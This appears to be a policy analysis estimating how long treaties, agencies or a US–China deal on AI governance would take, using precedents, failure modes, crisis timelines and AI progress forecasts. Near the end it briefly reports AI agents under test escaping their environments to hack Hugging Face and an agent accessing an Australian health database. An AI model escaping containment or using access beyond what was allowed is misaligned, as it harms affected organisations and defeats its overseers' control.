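| Framework convention | Work began | Years to adoption | Years to entry into force | Years to a first detailed rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | February 1991 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 14.0 (Kyoto Protocol) |
| Tobacco | May 1999 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 (in the convention itself) |
| Ozone | May 1981 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 7.6 (Montreal Protocol) |

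The upper end for adoption is the four years and eight months that the Council of Europe's AI convention took. The tobacco convention was the quickest to produce a detailed rule because its negotiators put one, on the size of health warnings, in the main text. That supports the hybrid design that Villalobos and Maas recommend for AI, but tobacco negotiators knew what a warning should look like, and there is no comparable consensus on what a safe training run looks like.

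A standing body needs a founding treaty first. China's AI organization went from proposal to signature in just under a year, and the IAEA went from Eisenhower's speech to an adopted statute in just under three. The ICAO convention was written in five weeks in 1944, but the table excludes that figure because the conference took place during a war and far fewer countries were invited. The ICAO convention took a little over two years to enter into force, and the IMO convention took ten. ICAO adopted its first annex less than three and a half years after its founding conference. The upper end of the table's range is IMO's ten years plus the three years that a slow technical rule takes.

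That arithmetic assumes that the founders grant the power to make binding rules at the start, which IMO's founders did not do.

Using existing agencies could avoid the time needed to found a new one. Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that the UN should update its existing institutions, because a single AI agency could not handle the variety of problems AI raises. ICAO could probably write a standard on AI in aircraft within one to three years. But no existing agency has authority over the training of general-purpose models, the source of most fears about loss of control. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global*, Oweke argues for some central coordination because a patchwork of standards can itself cause harm across borders.

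The ranges for the detailed worldwide treaty run from WIPO's quickest completed negotiations to its slowest, which were the design treaty for adoption and the Beijing Treaty for entry into force. The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, falls in the middle. The General Assembly decided in 2015 to negotiate it, and governments adopted it by consensus in June 2023 (The Star, *UN cannot allow violations of international law to become normalised*, 2024). It received the sixtieth ratification it needed in September 2025 and entered into force in January 2026, about ten and a half years after the decision to negotiate. The stage from adoption to entry into force took two years and seven months, well under WIPO's median of 4.8 years.

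These ranges leave out negotiations that fail. Governments proposed WIPO treaties on eighteen subjects after 1989, but only seven of those subjects had a treaty within eight years, and eight have none today. There is no comparable count for framework conventions or new agencies, so the ranges for those routes are probably too optimistic.

### A deal between two countries

Moscow and Washington negotiated four main nuclear treaties that show how long two rivals can take.

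| Treaty | Talks opened | Years to signature | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (ABM) | November 1969 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Intermediate-range missiles (INF) | November 1981 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Strategic weapons (START I) | June 1982 | 9.1 | 12.4 |
| New START | spring 2009 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The range for AI leaves out New START because it replaced a treaty whose inspections both sides had carried out for fifteen years. The ABM Treaty sets the low end, although it needed no inspectors because satellites could see the missile sites. The INF Treaty was the first to let each side's inspectors into the other's bases, so it is probably the better guide to an AI deal with real checks. Guest's four-year forecast is in the lower part of the range.

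A United States–China deal would cover far more of the world's AI development than any treaty among a hundred other countries. The deal would also depend on the rest of the two countries' relationship. Their presidents discuss AI in the same meetings as tariffs, and disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after they met in Shenzhen, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

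### Eight ways to fail

Talks on AI rules could go wrong in ways that other negotiations already have. The third column lists early signs that an outsider could check.

| Failure | Precedent | Early sign in AI talks | Route most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless mandate | broadcasters' treaty, under negotiation at WIPO since 1998 | the UN's review of the Dialogue extends it without giving it a text to work on | non-binding forum |
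| Linkage | broadcasting and copyright exceptions, each held back for the other | a group of states says it will accept safety rules only if talks on funding or chips keep pace | framework convention |
| Vague text | genetic resources treaty | "appropriate measures" replaces a number or a required test | framework convention |
| Postponed annex | WHO Pandemic Agreement | delegates adopt a treaty and leave limits or inspections to a later committee | framework convention |
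| Too few ratifications | WIPO's 1989 treaty on integrated circuits | fewer than four ratifications two years after adoption | detailed worldwide treaty |
| Key states outside | Mine Ban Treaty | American or Chinese delegates come only as observers, or stay away | any worldwide treaty |
| Flight to a rival forum | patents, taken from WIPO to the trade talks | countries with leading AI companies agree on testing standards elsewhere | standing body |
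| Rules overtaken by technology | broadcasting talks that began before catch-up television | a company passes a limit before the treaty takes effect | any treaty with no quick way to amend it |

The threshold of four ratifications is based on WIPO's record, where the Copyright Treaty and the two treaties of 2024 each had four after about two years. An AI treaty with fewer by then would be doing worse than treaties on subjects that get little attention from ministers.

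Linkage is the hardest sign to read because it can also make a deal possible. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that Balakrishnan said a lasting agreement must give every state a meaningful stake, and that Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI at the Geneva session. A fund helped bring poorer countries into the ozone treaties. Linkage becomes dangerous when delegates negotiate the fund and the safety rules in separate committees and each committee waits for the other.

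Rival forums are already competing for members. China has invited Singapore to join its World AI Cooperation Organization, and the United States leads an AI coalition called Pax Silica. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reports that South-East Asian governments have no common position on either. A country can belong to both and still support a UN convention, but a government citing its membership of one as a reason to skip the UN talks would be a warning sign.

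Vague texts and postponed annexes are easy to miss as failures because governments celebrate adopting them. The simplest check is to read the articles that would cost the largest AI companies money and see whether they are clear enough for anyone to tell a breach from compliance.

Avoiding one failure can cause another. If negotiators insist on precise limits, the United States or China may refuse to join, but a text that both would sign quickly might contain no limits. A new agency that uses tacit acceptance faces the same choice a little later, as the IMO did over its shipping-emissions rules.

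### What is different about AI

AI is changing faster than the technology covered by almost any earlier treaty. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train the largest models was growing four to five times a year. If a treaty set a ceiling at ten times the computation of the largest training run at the time of adoption, companies would reach it in about 20 months at fourfold annual growth. The climate convention was ratified quickly and still took 22 months to enter into force. On that schedule, companies would reach the ceiling before the treaty took effect.

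That may suit governments that want a limit, but it makes ratification harder, since countries would give up more by joining with each month of delay. Quick adjustments like those under the Montreal Protocol would ease the problem.

People usually see the small number of AI developers as a reason for optimism, because a treaty has to change the conduct of only a few companies. Nighat Dad, who served on the UN panel, told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them. The ozone talks had the same advantage. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and backed international limits in 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol.

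In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details. The comparison with DuPont holds only partly, because DuPont expected to sell substitutes for the gases it gave up, while an AI company that accepts a limit on its models has nothing similar to sell instead.

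Chesterman (2026) thinks the concentration of power makes agreement harder. His essay, *Architecture Without an Architect?*, reviews a book on global AI governance by Matthijs Maas. Maas often writes about what "we" should do, and Chesterman objects that no such "we" exists. States control markets, chips and infrastructure, while a few companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards, and neither group has much reason to act for a common purpose. He adds that companies accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. If he is right, an AI treaty would have to win over companies as well as governments. WIPO's record would then be only a partial guide because, although publishers delayed the Marrakesh Treaty for years, nobody needed their technical help to carry it out.

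Governments also treat AI as a source of national power. On the day he announced the presidents' agreement on military decisions, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That week his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad. In WIPO's negotiations, by contrast, no side was trying to deny another the product under discussion.

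Checking compliance is the other large difference. Inspectors can count missiles, and satellites can see large data centres and their cooling equipment. The principle that Bessent announced in November is much harder to check, because a strike looks the same from outside whether a person or a program approved it. A ceiling on training falls between the two. Inspectors can count chips, but proving what the chips have computed requires access to the companies' systems, and both governments guard that access. Even the richer members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which were not each other's main rivals, took an average of 9.4 years over their inspection agreements.

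### Whether a crisis would shorten the path

Chesterman argues that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He acknowledges that governments can act quickly without a war, as they did over ozone. But climate change shows that even a clear scientific consensus may not be enough, and he thinks that on AI there is neither a consensus nor much willingness among governments to act together.

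History supports him on the need for a shock better than it supports the hope that a shock makes rules come quickly.

| Crisis | Binding result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | duty to report nuclear accidents, October 1986 | 6 months |
| End of the First World War, November 1918 | League of Nations, January 1920 | 1 year 2 months |
| Loss of flight MH370, March 2014 | aircraft-tracking standard, March 2016 | 2 years |
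| COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | amended health regulations, September 2025 | 5 years 8 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | convention on reactor safety, October 1996 | 10 years 6 months |
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | IAEA, July 1957 | 11 years 11 months |

The list includes only crises that led to some international action, so it overstates their effect. Even among these, the longest wait was more than twenty times the shortest. The two quickest cases drew on earlier work, the IAEA's guidelines in one and wartime plans for a League in the other. The slow cases involved duties that limited governments' control of their own industry or weapons. COVID-19 prompted talks but did not settle the dispute over sharing vaccines. An AI disaster could leave a similar dispute if one country's companies caused it and another country's citizens were harmed.

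A crisis therefore mostly removes the wait before talks begin. It would make the low end of each range more likely, but states would still have to ratify a founding treaty and agree on who inspects whom.

Events in 2026 offered a small test of whether AI incidents prompt governments to act. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to the UN panel. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The same day, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and three days later the United States and China announced their incident channel. It is hard to know how much the incidents contributed to these steps, and governments adopted no binding rule.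 Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Incident reporting is the one subject on which a binding rule might come much sooner than the five routes suggest. Singapore's Tan Kiat How named evaluation and incident reporting as common ground for governments with different approaches (Lee 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also thinks international action might be achievable on sharing information about incidents.

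A treaty of this kind would resemble the one on reporting nuclear accidents, but negotiators would find it harder to define a reportable AI incident. Nuclear fallout sets off detectors in other countries, but a company may not know that one of its agents has escaped. One to two years from a decision to negotiate seems reasonable, but this is only a guess.

### The ranges and the pace of AI

If governments formally took up each of the four binding routes in 2027, the ranges would give these dates.

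| Route | In force | First detailed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | 2030–2034 | 2033–2041 |
| Standing body with tacit acceptance | 2029–2037 | 2030–2040 |
| Detailed worldwide treaty | 2034–2051 | 2034–2051 |
| Deal between the United States and China | 2030–2039 | 2030–2039 |

A start in 2027 is optimistic for the routes that need American consent. If the United States stayed out until its next president took office in January 2029 and then joined immediately, every date for those routes would be two years later.

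Whether these dates are early enough depends on which AI forecast one believes. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 10 per cent chance by 2027. Almost every route would finish before 2047. But the researchers answered before most of today's systems existed, and they would probably give earlier dates now.

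AI companies have expected much faster progress. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive as early as 2026, though he said it might take much longer. Company heads have an interest in making impressive forecasts, but by September 2026 he was using his to argue for slowing down, which does not obviously help sell AI. If forecasts like his are even roughly right, none of these routes would produce a detailed binding rule by the time governments first needed one.

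AI models could improve a great deal during the talks. In March 2025 METR, a group that tests AI models, found that the length of the software tasks the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The shortest wait for a detailed rule in the table is three years. If METR's rate held from 2027 to 2030, models would handle tasks about 35 times longer at the end than at the beginning. A framework convention might need seven years to enter into force, and over that period the factor would be about 4,000. That figure is too large to be a useful forecast, but it implies that nobody drafting an article in 2027 could know what it would apply to.
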